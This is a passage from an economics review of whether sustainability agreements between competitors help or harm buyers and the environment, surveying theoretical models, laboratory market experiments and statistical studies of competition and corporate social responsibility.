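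More importantly, firms would not want the agreements that help buyers. If γ is 0.5 and investment leaves unit costs unchanged, buyers gain only when *r* is between 0.75 and about 0.87, whereas firms gain only when *r* is above 1.975. When investment is cheap, firms spend so much competing on sustainability that they would be better off without the agreement. The table uses *r* = 2, just inside the range where firms gain. At that value, each firm earns only 0.02 more from the output agreement, while buyers lose about 9. With more than two firms, buyers always lose.

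Schinkel and Spiegel found that if firms coordinating their investment had to pass the fair-share test, they would choose the same level as when competing, 2.71 in the example, so the agreement would achieve nothing. An output agreement that would otherwise hurt buyers could pass only if the firms produced as much as they did when competing. With output fixed, neither firm could use investment to make its rival produce less, and the sustainability level would fall to 2.54.

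An exemption may even help firms keep a bad agreement. If firms build their plants once and then compete for years, an agreement to invest little will collapse without a binding contract, because rivals have no later round of investment in which to retaliate against a firm that builds a cleaner plant than agreed. Schinkel and Spiegel assumed that exempted agreements could be binding, which would prevent this collapse.

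### Firms that care about the cause

Some managers want to reduce pollution even when it doesn't pay. Schinkel and Treuren (2024), in *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement*, added firms with such managers to the model and found that agreements on CSR still reduced CSR. The agreements weakened both the profit motive for CSR and the firms' own commitment to it.

*Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement*, Schinkel and Treuren's 2021 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the result also held when they varied how much buyers would pay, let firms set prices, and allowed agreements that covered only some of the firms. Any agreement profitable enough for firms to propose made buyers worse off. Buyers lost more than firms gained, so firms could not fully compensate them and still benefit from the agreement.

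Schinkel and Treuren's alternative is a mandatory standard, with firms still competing on output and price. This always leaves buyers and firms together better off than an output agreement that reaches the same level of CSR, because it does not restrict supply. The comparison assumes a government that can choose and enforce the right standard. Schinkel and Spiegel acknowledged that governments may lack the information to do so, but thought self-regulation would distort the standard too.

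All these checks keep one assumption, which is that buyers will pay at least something for responsible production.

### How large a spillover has to be

The result on joint investment reverses if a firm's investment helps its rival enough. To allow for this, Schinkel and Spiegel added a spillover *s* to the price equation:

*p*₁ = *a* + *v*₁ + *sv*₂ − *q*₁ − γ*q*₂.

If *s* is 0.3, an improvement that makes buyers willing to pay €1 more for one firm's product also makes them willing to pay 30 cents more for the other's. An extra unit of *v*₁ now changes the rival's output by (2*s* − γ)/(4 − γ²). This is negative when *s* is below γ/2 and positive when it is above. So the critical level is

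*s* = γ/2.

Above the critical spillover level, firms that coordinate their investment invest more than competing firms would. If γ is 0.5, the spillover has to exceed 25 cents per euro, and above about 37 cents joint investment also delivers more than an output agreement. Schinkel has reported that the critical level appears to be the same with more than two firms.

The critical level rises as the products become closer substitutes, so a given spillover is least likely to be large enough where firms compete most fiercely. The model probably overstates this difficulty in some industries because it treats *s* and γ as independent. People who see two brands as interchangeable may also forget which one cleaned up its factories, so *s* and γ may both be high.

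The formula also suggests that an authority could check how rivals' sales changed after a firm improved its product. If they fell, the spillover was too small to justify joint investment. If they rose, joint investment may still not be justified, because customers may have switched to rivals to avoid a higher price.

### Buyers who follow one another

The most developed model on the other side comes from Inderst and colleagues, in *Firm Competition and Cooperation with Norm-Based Preferences for Sustainability*. Their buyers care about what other people buy. The extra amount that someone will pay for the cleaner product is

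*z* + *gS*,

where *z* is its direct value to that person, *S* is the share of all purchases that are clean, and *g* is the strength of the social norm. Each firm either adopts the cleaner product or doesn't. Adoption requires a one-off investment *K* and raises the cost of each unit. Two firms can adopt, while a fringe of other producers sells only the ordinary product.

In the first case, two firms each compete with the fringe for half of the buyers and never with each other. Here *z* just covers the extra cost per unit, *g* is €8, and *K* is €3 for every buyer in the whole market. If only one firm adopts the cleaner product, half of all purchases become clean, so its buyers will pay €4 more than the extra unit cost. Because the firm sells to half the market, it earns €2 per buyer in the whole market and loses €1 after paying for the investment. If both firms adopt, the €4 premium rises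 to €8 and each firm gains €1. The outcome is therefore stable whether both firms keep the ordinary product or both adopt the cleaner one.

This is a coordination game with a real first-mover disadvantage, which cooperation can remove. But in this extreme case the two firms are not really competitors.

Now suppose that the two firms compete only with each other. When just one firm is clean, a norm makes buyers more responsive to price. A price cut by the clean firm wins customers, which strengthens the norm and wins more customers, so the clean and dirty firms compete more fiercely. If both are clean, they compete away the premium and earn what they did when both were dirty, minus the cost of the investment.

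For one set of values in the formulas, each firm earns 50 if both are dirty and 40 if both are clean. If only one is clean, it earns 36 after investing and its dirty rival earns 30. A firm that expects its rival to switch will therefore switch too, because it earns 40 instead of 30, so competition might make both firms clean. If the two firms are free to talk, they will instead agree to stay dirty and earn 50 each.

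Most markets lie between these extremes. Let *M* be the share of buyers for whom the two firms compete directly, and *v* the direct value of the cleaner product minus its extra unit cost. Switching together earns each firm (1 − *M*)/2 × (*v* + *g*), all of it from buyers whom it contests with the fringe, and costs it *K*. When both outcomes are stable, the firms therefore prefer the clean one only if

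*M* < 1 − 2*K*/(*v* + *g*).

With the values from the first example, the firms must compete directly for less than a quarter of the buyers. The exact formula depends on firms charging different prices to different groups, but Inderst and colleagues found a similar cutoff in a numerical example where each firm charged everyone the same price. In the abstract of the version published in 2023, they wrote that cooperation helps when competition among the potential adopters is "very low" and the cleaner product increases their joint market share enough.

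This is a serious difficulty for agreements that cover a whole industry. If every producer signs, the firms have no outsiders to win customers from, so they have little reason to choose the clean outcome unless it attracts new buyers or keeps existing ones from leaving. Agreements among small firms facing many outsiders look much more promising. The Commission's safe harbour already gives more leeway to agreements covering no more than 20% of the market.

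Inderst and colleagues also had some evidence that such norms exist. In a survey by the Dutch competition authority, 1,603 people chose between kinds of chicken meat, each described as chosen by many or few other consumers. People were willing to pay markedly less for the less humane chicken when few others still bought it. They would also pay more for humane chicken when many others bought it, but this effect was smaller. The purchases were hypothetical, but the comparison is useful because the survey varied other people's behaviour separately from the chickens' living conditions.

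The finding suggests that cooperation may fail the fair-share test in the case where it works best, because the firms then charge buyers the whole premium. If part of that premium comes from embarrassment about the ordinary product, buyers are paying to avoid an embarrassment that barely existed before the switch. In the model, this leaves them worse off unless cleaner production benefits them in some other way. Schinkel and his co-authors reached a similar result by a different route, finding that the agreements firms want are often bad for their customers.

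Firms can also solve a coordination problem without an agreement. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Albuquerque and Cabral, 2022) models firms that publicly commit to a mission beyond maximising their own value. In the model, the commitment changes firms' behaviour in ways that eventually benefit their shareholders. Under some conditions, choosing a mission is a pure coordination game, so one firm could lead.

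### Where the models disagree

The two sides reach different conclusions, but in both models cooperation can raise sustainability only if one firm's improvement makes improving more worthwhile for its rival, or at least takes little from that rival. Schinkel himself lists social norms among possible spillovers.

**Willingness to pay** accounts for much of the disagreement. In the extended version of Schinkel and Spiegel's model, each unit of sustainability can add to production costs. If it adds less than buyers will pay for it, firms invest, but they invest less when they coordinate. If it adds more, no firm invests, with or without an agreement. The usual claim about first-mover disadvantage concerns the second case. The finding that agreements reduce sustainability therefore applies mostly to industries where firms would have invested anyway. For other industries, the model supports a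 different objection, which is that permission to cooperate does not make investment profitable.

Inderst and colleagues avoid this objection by allowing willingness to pay to grow as a product becomes normal, so buyers who would not cover its extra cost while it is unusual might do so later.

**The size of the first step** also matters. With a cost of *rv*²/2, a very small improvement costs almost nothing, so each firm makes at least a small one whenever buyers will pay a little more than the extra unit cost. The model therefore rules out the deadlock that companies describe. Its cost assumption seems reasonable for giving chickens more space, but not for replacing a blast furnace, where the firm must spend a large sum before it has anything to sell.

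However, a large first step does not create a deadlock by itself. In Inderst and colleagues' model without the norm, if buyers like the cleaner product enough and its fixed cost is moderate, one firm adopts it and the other does not. Going first is then better than going second, because the first firm recovers its investment from a larger market share. If the second firm also adopted, that advantage would disappear and neither firm could recover the cost.

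### Agreements made to head off a law

None of these models includes a government that might act if the firms do not. Under a credible threat of regulation, firms may agree to a costly standard because they expect a law to cost them more, even if buyers will pay nothing for the improvement.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this threat in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens who want a law must first spend time and money organising. Firms can deter them by voluntarily improving just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would bring citizens a benefit of 10 and that campaigning for it would take time and money worth 4. Campaigning would leave them 6 better off, so a voluntary improvement worth slightly more than 6 would stop the campaign. Citizens are no worse off than if they had campaigned for the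 law, and the firms avoid stricter rules. The three also found that American firms cut toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups, which the study used to measure the threat, had grown.

With many firms, the benefit of heading off a law spills over to firms that did nothing to prevent it, as in the airline example. This is probably the best theoretical case for an agreement among purely selfish firms, because it explains why they would want a higher standard and why none of them would adopt it alone. Rasha Ahmed and Kathleen Segerson (2011) applied the theory of voluntary agreements to the joint elimination of polluting products, which is close to what the washing machine producers did. Such an agreement is easy to monitor, because anyone can check whether a product is still on sale.

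The public can still lose. With the invented figures, if officials had been ready to pass the law without a campaign, the voluntary improvement would leave citizens almost 4 worse off. Comparing the agreement with ordinary competition would miss this loss, since 6 is still better than nothing. An authority judging such an agreement would need to estimate how likely the law was and how strict it would have been. The threat of a law must also stay credible after the agreement begins, or the firms will lose their reason to comply.

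### The argument about cartel greenwashing

Schinkel and Treuren argued in a 2021 ProMarket article that competitors allowed to coordinate will try to provide the smallest public benefit that wins approval, in return for the largest price rise they can get. Schinkel and Spiegel noted that even where sustainability costs more than buyers will pay for it, firms might invest in some of it to gain a legal defence for an agreement that raises prices.

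Schinkel and Treuren argued that an authority would get less sustainability from such firms if it also counted benefits to people who don't buy the product. Suppose that an agreement raises the price by €1, and that each step towards cleaner production is worth 10 cents to buyers and another 10 cents to everyone else, per unit sold. An authority that counts only buyers' benefits can demand ten steps to offset the price rise, but one that counts everyone's can demand only five, because each step then counts for 20 cents. Buyers would pay €1 more and get 50 cents' worth of benefit. Schinkel and Treuren added that poorer customers may bear much of this cost, while richer people who already bought the cleaner version enjoy the environmental benefit for free.

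The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the firms would have accepted the stricter terms. If ten steps would have made the agreement unprofitable, the choice is between five steps and whatever the firms would have done as rivals. Schinkel and Treuren's own model implies that this will be the usual case, since in it no profitable agreement fully compensates buyers. The main danger of the looser test is then the extra agreements it allows. Five steps are better for the environment if the firms would have taken two under competition, but if they would have taken six, the authority has approved both higher prices and more pollution. To tell these cases apart, the authority has to know what the firms would have done without the agreement, and the firms asking for permission hold most of that information.

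## Laboratory experiments on competition and responsible choices

A competition authority never sees the same industry both with and without an agreement. Experimenters can get closer to that comparison by setting up many small markets in a laboratory and letting the sellers make agreements in only some of them. The participants are usually students and the sums are small, but the money is real and choosing the cheap product does real harm.

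Few experimenters have tested agreements between competitors. Most have studied whether markets make people behave less responsibly, or whether responsible sellers lose money. Either could be true even if such agreements were useless.

### Sellers who may agree on what to sell

Gomez Martinez and colleagues ran the most direct test, a set of three experiments with 368 students at the University of Amsterdam. In the first, each market had two sellers, one buyer and a bystander, and everyone started a round with 70 francs, worth €7. The sellers could offer either of two goods, each worth 80 francs to the buyer. The "unfair" good cost nothing to make, but the bystander lost all 70 francs if the buyer bought it. The "fair" good cost its seller 15 francs and harmed nobody. Each seller chose a good, saw the other's choice, and then set a price. The buyer could buy from one seller or refuse both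 goods.

In some sessions the sellers could first agree on which good each would sell. One of them proposed a combination, and the other could accept it or make a counter-proposal. The computer enforced any agreement, but the sellers could not discuss prices. There were 24 rounds, and the groups changed after each one.

The other two experiments varied this design. One replaced the bystander with the climate, and the experimenters paid for €7 of carbon offsets unless the buyer chose the unfair good. The other kept the bystander, but the only agreement the sellers could make was that both would sell the fair good, and both had to vote for it.

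| Share of rounds, without → with agreements | Harm to a bystander | Harm to the climate | Vote on both selling fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer bought the fair good | 65% → 64% | 35% → 35% | 71% → 65% |
| Both sellers offered fair | 43% → 55% | 18% → 23% | 45% → 50% |
| Both sellers offered unfair | 13% → 22% | 46% → 52% | 13% → 20% |
| One of each | 43% → 23% | 36% → 25% | 42% → 30% |

Letting sellers make agreements had no statistically significant effect on how often buyers bought the fair good in any of the experiments, but it did reduce variety. In the first experiment, sellers who could agree were more likely to both offer the fair good, but also more likely to both offer the unfair one, and the two effects cancelled out. Buyers could find at least one fair good in 87% of rounds without agreements and in 78% with them.

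The theory behind the experiment predicted the opposite, that selfish sellers would agree to offer different goods to avoid a price war. But sellers accepted 75% of proposals that both sell the fair good and 56% of proposals that both sell the unfair one, and only 35% of proposals to sell different goods. Gomez Martinez and colleagues suggest that sellers wanted to conform, or were reluctant to be the one selling the less profitable fair good.

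The vote is the closest of the three designs to what a competition authority might allow, and its result is the most discouraging. Sellers could not use the vote to agree to do harm, yet they both offered the unfair good more often than sellers who had no vote. These cases must all come from the 58% of rounds in which the vote failed, and they make up about a third of those rounds. The experimenters left open why this happened. One possible reason is that a seller who votes yes and sees the vote fail learns that the rival voted no, whereas a seller who never votes can still hope that the rival will offer the fair good.

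Agreements may also have affected prices. When both sellers in the first experiment offered the fair good, they charged an average of 31 francs if they had agreed to do so and 24 francs if they had not. The sellers who reached agreements may have differed from the others, but we would expect this gap if agreeing on a product makes it easier to avoid competing on price, which is part of the worry about cartel greenwashing.

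There is one hint that letting sellers make agreements can help. Before the markets opened, the experimenters measured how much money each participant would give up for a stranger. When both sellers were people who would give up nothing, buyers bought the fair good in 20% of rounds without agreements and 63% with them, and prices seemed to rise too. But this comparison covers only 48 rounds, and its published figures are inconsistent. With agreements, exactly one seller reportedly offered the fair good in 80% of rounds and both did in none, so 40% of the goods offered should have been fair, but the reported share is 60%. In the climate experiment, purely selfish sellers were no more likely to offer different goods from each other with agreements than without.

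The main result also has limits. The first experiment had only 17 separate groups of participants, so it could have missed a change of several percentage points in fair purchases. The significance tests also did not account for people in the same group meeting repeatedly. A stricter test would weaken the evidence of reduced variety, although variety fell in all three experiments.

A bigger problem is that going first probably did not cost these sellers anything, so an agreement had no first-mover disadvantage to remove. Two sellers of the same good have to undercut each other, so a seller with an unfair rival can gain by offering something different. In the climate experiment, a seller with an unfair rival earned an average of 5.0 francs from trading by going fair and 4.8 by staying unfair. Gomez Martinez and colleagues conclude that their findings are evidence against exemptions for CSR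 agreements. The findings do show that permission can be useless or harmful where firms could already act alone, but they are much weaker evidence about industries where first movers lose money.

### Whether competition lowers responsible conduct

The Amsterdam markets were a smaller version of the one in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015). Firms in that market could produce cheaply and harm third parties, or pay more to avoid the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and buyers kept choosing the harmless product throughout the experiment. Its average price was 56% of its value to the buyer, compared with 48% for the harmful version, according to Gomez Martinez and colleagues.

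The experimenters then increased competition among sellers, and responsible behaviour generally persisted. It also persisted when buyers had less information. This is probably the most relevant laboratory evidence on whether competition drives out responsible conduct, because the experimenters varied the amount of competition within a market instead of comparing behaviour with and without a market.

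The harmful product was significantly more common in China than in Switzerland, so demand for responsible products in one country is a poor guide to demand in another. Demand can also change within a country. When Bartling, Valero and Weber varied consumers' incomes in a laboratory market, richer consumers bought a larger share of responsible products. That fits the experience of the organic wine growers in Occitanie.

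People seem to behave somewhat less responsibly in these markets than when they make a similar choice alone. In the Swiss sample, consumers made the fair choice 14 percentage points more often outside the market, but Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, note that this difference was not significant in some versions of the analysis. The difference was slightly larger in China.

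The best-known evidence for a stronger effect is an experiment in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), in which people chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals due to be killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% took €10 and let the mouse die. In the market version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Over ten rounds, 72% of the 36 sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less.

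In a market with many traders, sellers asked for only about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). Falk and Szech did not find a similar effect when people traded store credit, which harms nobody. They suggested that traders may feel less responsible for the outcome, take the market as a sign that trading is acceptable, or focus on bargaining and forget its consequences.

However, they compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of trading. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters cancelled a donation of 60 francs for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. Participants either decided alone or bargained in pairs, and each group did so either once or ten times. The table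 shows the share willing to accept 10 francs or less at least once.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The replication reproduced Falk and Szech's result when it compared one decision made alone with ten rounds of bargaining, as they had. But when the number of rounds was held constant, the market made no significant difference, whereas repetition did. Repetition mattered partly because ten rounds give a person ten chances to accept a low price. Using each person's median price instead, the experimenters found a share of 57% both in the market and outside it, still well above the share after one round. They suggest that people who had behaved well in one round may have felt entitled to behave worse in another.

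The falling prices in the larger mouse market are also weaker evidence than they look. When many sellers compete, the price depends on the most willing sellers, so it can fall even if nobody's values have changed. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthias Sutter and co-authors on this point.

These experiments do little to support the claim that firms need protection from competition to behave well. In the paired version of the mouse experiment and in its replication, nobody faced a rival. Either person could prevent the harm by refusing to trade, but a single firm in a large industry usually can't prevent harm that way.

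### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Economists use the term "replacement excuse" for the argument that a firm's restraint achieves nothing because a competitor would take its place. Companies often make this argument alongside the one about first-mover disadvantage, which concerns what restraint costs the firm. An airline might be able to afford to drop a route but see no point in doing so, because a competitor would fly it instead.

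Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway by changing how much each trader could buy or sell. Every trade reduced a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade a single unit. In another, each could trade three units, but the market was three times as large, so one person's refusal still mattered about as much. In a third, any trader could serve the whole market, so one person's refusal did not prevent any harm.

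In the markets where refusal mattered, participants behaved less morally than people deciding alone for the same number of rounds, though the decline was partial. This conflicts somewhat with the leprosy experiment. In the market where refusal prevented nothing, the amount traded was statistically indistinguishable from what completely selfish people would trade. In that market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that brought them tiny gains and did comparatively large harm, versus 16% in the single-unit market and 32% in the larger market where refusal still mattered.

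Most participants traded, although a few unscrupulous traders could have produced the high volume on their own. The decline was just as large in groups made up only of people with middling moral preferences. In another test, the experimenters showed participants selected results from earlier sessions. When these results led participants to expect more trading by others, they traded more themselves.

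Bartling and Özdemir (2023) were more optimistic in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. In their experiments, someone else might take a profitable but harmful opportunity if the participant declined it. Their data were consistent with a clear social norm limiting people's use of this possibility as an excuse to act selfishly. A 2017 version of the paper made the stronger claim that people did not use the excuse at all where a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to be selfish where there was no such norm.

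Ziegler's results suggest that a norm is not always enough to prevent selfish choices. Of 1,022 participants, 841 rated taking €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF as socially inappropriate. They considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, yet behaved far worse in the one where they were replaceable. The two teams used different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

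If replaceability is the problem, an agreement could in theory solve it, because refusing to do harm makes a difference once everyone else has promised to refuse. But the agreement would have to include nearly everyone who could step in. If it covered only the 20% of the market that the safe harbour allows, its members could still argue that someone else would do the harm anyway.

Nobody tried such an agreement in the UNICEF markets. The Amsterdam vote comes closest, since either seller could serve the only buyer, and a successful vote ruled out the unfair good. The vote succeeded in the 42% of rounds where both sellers voted yes, but fair purchases did not rise overall.

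### Whether responsible sellers lose out

Responsible sellers gave up some profit on each sale in the first Amsterdam experiment. Without agreements, the fair good sold for an average of 25 francs and the unfair good for 18. The buyer therefore covered about 7 of the extra 15 francs that the fair good cost to make, which left its seller with 10 francs, compared with 18 for the seller of an unfair good. Many sellers accepted this. Those who had shown more concern for strangers beforehand were more likely to offer the fair good, which suggests that they were not just trying to maximize profit.

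In the climate experiment, by contrast, the premium for the fair good covered almost its entire extra cost, even though fewer people cared about the harm. The fair good sold for 34 francs and the unfair one for 19. A likely reason is that sellers of the fair good had fewer competitors selling the same thing. When agreements became possible, the price of the fair good fell to 28 francs. Gomez Martinez and colleagues say the price fell because sellers of the fair good more often faced a rival who also sold it.

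A responsible seller earned a premium by being different and lost it when a rival followed, which is almost the reverse of first-mover disadvantage. A firm in that position has a reason to go first, and it may have little interest in an agreement that commits its rivals to do the same.

Pigors and Rockenbach (2015), in *Consumer Social Responsibility*, also found that competition can reward responsible firms. In their laboratory markets, responsible sellers earned more when they had competitors, as long as they did not charge too much extra. A monopolist earned less by being responsible. This makes sense if buyers reward good conduct by choosing one seller over another, since a monopolist's customers have no other seller to choose.

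In these experiments, whether responsible sellers lost money depended on how many buyers cared, how much more the responsible product cost, and how many rivals also offered it. They did not always lose money, even when the responsible product cost more and some buyers refused to pay for it.

### What a laboratory market leaves out

The most important thing these experiments leave out is probably the risk of fixed investment. An Amsterdam seller paid the extra 15 francs only after selling a fair good, so a seller who offered one and found no buyer lost nothing. A steelmaker, by contrast, has to pay for a new furnace whether or not customers come.

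The Amsterdam experiment also did not reproduce competition over time. Sellers met new people each round, and the experimenters paid them for just one randomly chosen decision. A pioneer never had to survive years of losses while waiting for rivals to follow, and rivals had no time to learn that the pioneer's product was selling well. The computer also carried out any agreement, which removed the main difficulty of keeping one. Real firms can promise to switch and then delay, so in this respect agreements were easier to keep in the experiment than they would be in a real market.

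The lack of reputation and brands could bias the results in either direction. Anonymous sellers can't build a reputation for responsible production that lets them charge more later, so the experiments may overstate the cost of going first. But laboratory buyers know for certain which good is harmful, and real buyers often don't, so the experiments may also understate it.

There is some evidence that behaviour in these markets carries over to real purchases. Gomez Martinez and colleagues cite a finding by Dirk Engelmann and co-authors that people who acted responsibly in experimental markets also tended to prefer a fair-trade chocolate bar to an ordinary one. They also say that experiments with professionals often give results similar to those with students. But students who give up a euro or two to avoid harming a stranger don't have to answer to shareholders, as managers do. If managers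 are more selfish than students, fewer firms will act responsibly on their own, and the small group of selfish sellers, for whom agreements seemed to help, matters much more.

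## Statistical studies of competition and company responsibility

Studies of real companies include shareholders, fixed investments and years of rivalry, which laboratory experiments leave out. If firms hold back because they fear being undercut, they should do less for the public when cheaper rivals arrive. In *Competition and Sustainability*, Schinkel (2022) wrote that the key premise behind exemptions for cooperation is that companies will take more responsibility when they cooperate than when they compete.

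To study how competition affects corporate social responsibility (CSR), economists have looked for changes in competition that the firms did not cause, such as cuts in import tariffs. Comparing competitive industries with sheltered ones would not isolate the effect of competition, because executives who plan for the long term may favour CSR and also prefer industries with little competition, and a firm may use CSR to discourage rivals from entering.

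### When cheaper rivals arrive

Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied 34 large cuts in American tariffs on manufactured goods in the 1990s. Although the average tariff fell only from 2.6% to 1.3%, affected firms became 38% more likely to mention growing competition in their annual reports, compared with 7% for similar unaffected firms. Flammer matched 254 affected firms with 254 firms of similar size, profitability and past CSR in related industries, then compared how the two groups changed.

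The CSR measure came from KLD, a firm that advises socially minded investors and lists each company's "strengths", such as good benefits for employees. In the three years after a tariff cut, the affected firms gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the others, an increase of 18–23% over their starting average of 1.75. Larger tariff cuts had larger effects.

First-mover disadvantage would lead us to expect the opposite, but more than four-fifths of the improvement was in how the firms treated their employees and customers. They gained 0.17 strengths in their treatment of employees, 0.13 in their treatment of customers, 0.06 on the environment and practically none for society at large. Better benefits help a firm keep its staff, and better products help it keep its customers, so these improvements may pay for themselves. The case for exemptions is mostly about externalities, where the firms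 improved least.

A more recent study measured emissions directly. *When market frictions reduce carbon performance improves*, on the blog of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), summarises work that Manuel Kathan and three co-authors presented in December 2025. After large and unexpected US tariff cuts, affected firms reduced their emissions relative to revenue by 20–25% for their own production and by 10–15% for the energy they bought. Total emissions did not rise.

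These results are harder to dismiss as public relations. But burning less fuel also saves money, so competition may have pushed firms to stop wasting energy. In that case, the results would provide little evidence about whether firms would adopt a practice that permanently raises their costs. In response to competition, firms with low emissions tended to invest in deeper improvements, while heavy emitters were more likely to adopt visible environmental measures and reorganise their assets and financing.

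Jie Chen and three co-authors found less misconduct among firms facing stronger competitive threats, and a significant fall in misconduct after large tariff cuts, according to their summary, *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). These firms also spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. The effect was stronger where managers had more incentive to neglect their duties, which suggests that competition worked partly by disciplining lax managers. One limitation is that the data include only misconduct that somebody detected.

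All three studies concern the arrival of foreign competitors, often with lower costs. An American manufacturer that cannot match their prices has a particular reason to stand out in some other way. The studies also cover only rising competition, whereas an agreement between competitors reduces it. Flammer could not test the effect of falling competition because the data contained only two large tariff increases.

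### Clean cars and buyers who care

Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, asked whether the effect of competition depends on how much buyers care about pollution. In their model, two firms start level, and one gets a chance to develop a car that is γ times cleaner. If it succeeds, it takes the whole market and keeps a share *m* of the revenue as profit:

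*m* = 1 − 1/γᵟ.

Here δ measures how much buyers care. If the firm fails, it shares the market with its rival and earns only (1 − Δ)*m*. The number Δ measures competition and runs from ½, when the firms collude perfectly on price, to 1, when competition eliminates their profit. Success is therefore worth Δ*m* more than failure. If reaching a probability *z* of success costs κ*z*²/2, the firm chooses

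*z* = Δ*m*/κ.

Suppose the new car pollutes half as much, δ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The firm then aims for a 29% chance of success under full competition and 15% under perfect price collusion. But if buyers don't care, *m* is zero, and the firm does no clean research however strong the competition is.

To test this, Aghion and colleagues compared the patents of 7,060 firms in the car industry in 1998–2002 with those in 2008–2012. They counted patents on electric and hydrogen cars as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. They estimated each firm's exposure to environmental attitudes and competition in 25 countries, giving more weight to countries where the firm had previously filed more patents.

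Where environmental concern rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between firms), clean patents grew about 16% more than dirty ones. The difference was 20% where competition was also one standard deviation stronger than average. Competition by itself had almost no effect. About two-thirds of the extra effect of competition came from slower growth in dirty patents. The rest came from faster growth in clean patents, but this part was not statistically significant.

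Patents are a more concrete measure than CSR scores, but they are still only an indirect measure of cleaner air. Competition also makes cars cheaper, so people buy more of them, and in the model this can raise total pollution even as research shifts toward cleaner technology. Firms in the model collude on prices but never on research, so it does not cover an agreement about how clean the cars should be.

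Public policy also seems to matter more than attitudes or competition. The share of clean patents rose by 35 percentage points between the two periods. Aghion and colleagues attribute about 20 of those points to fuel prices, which roughly doubled, including tax. Changes in attitudes and competition together slightly reduced the share, because people in most of the countries became less concerned about the environment.

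### Stricter competition laws

Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied competition laws directly instead of tariffs, which are only an indirect guide to competition policy. They used data on 1,789 manufacturers in 47 countries from 2002 to 2015, and compared each firm with itself as its country's competition law changed. When the law became stricter by one standard deviation, a firm's CSR score rose by about 5 points (a quarter of a standard deviation), on a scale where the average firm scores around 50.

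A country scores lower on the index of strictness if firms can defend an anticompetitive agreement by pointing to its efficiency or its benefit to the public. However, rules on agreements make up only a sixth of the index, which also covers mergers, dominant firms, and the powers of courts and authorities. Ding and colleagues did not measure the effect of those defences separately, so we cannot tell from their result whether allowing them reduces CSR.

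The main reason to doubt the result is that a government that tightens competition law may also be making other reforms that affect CSR. The estimate barely changed when Ding and colleagues controlled for financial development, the quality of public institutions and economic freedom, and earlier changes in CSR did not predict changes in the law. But the competition law index stops in 2010, so they had to assume that no law changed in the last five years of the study.

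The effect was more than twice as large among firms that had more market power beforehand, where a stricter law should matter most. In countries where people place more value on the environment and fair treatment, it was about twice as large as in the whole sample, much as one would expect from the car study. It was smaller among firms that had trouble raising money. This gives some support to companies that say they can't afford to go first, although cheaper finance might help them as much as an agreement with competitors.

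### When customers want the rule broken

The economist Andrei Shleifer made the opposite case in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). In Ding and colleagues' summary, he argued that if one firm cuts costs by employing children, its rivals must do the same or risk going out of business. This is an argument about how competition could work, and it is close to the usual claim about first-mover disadvantage.

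The best statistical evidence of such a race to the bottom comes from vehicle emissions tests in New York State. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 private stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at roughly $11 or $27, depending on the area, so stations could not compete on price. But they could compete for a driver's repair business, which might be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

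Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. New stations, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient when competitors were nearby.

Stations might cluster in places where people drive cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. They also examined stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These stations had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient where more stations were nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

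An honest station in this market has a first-mover disadvantage. But an agreement to test honestly would only commit the stations to obey the law, so they would hardly need an exemption for it. More inspections, or testing by the state, would address the problem more directly. Competition may explain only part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed an older test, which was easier to manipulate.

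Bennett and colleagues cite similar findings from other markets. When a third agency began rating bonds, the ratings that issuers paid for became more generous. American liver-transplant centres facing competition admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, to make them look sicker and move them up the waiting list. Because the centres all did this, patients ended up with about the same priority as if every centre had been honest. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which an enforceable promise of honesty would have saved the centres some trouble.

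Evidence on manufacturers is more mixed. American firms cut their emissions relative to revenue when tariffs fell, but stronger competition seems to have worsened firms' social performance in some Chinese industries in the early 2000s. Bennett and colleagues also cite a study that linked competition with tax avoidance by Chinese manufacturers. That finding fits Shleifer's argument about costs better than the emissions tests do, because customers did not ask for tax avoidance.

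### What price-fixing firms did for society

None of these studies observed competitors acting together. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Corporate Misconduct* (Ferrés and Marcet, 2021) came closest. It followed 80 American listed firms that took part in 56 illegal price-fixing cartels between 1998 and 2012, and compared their CSR scores before, during and after collusion with those of similar firms in the same industries.

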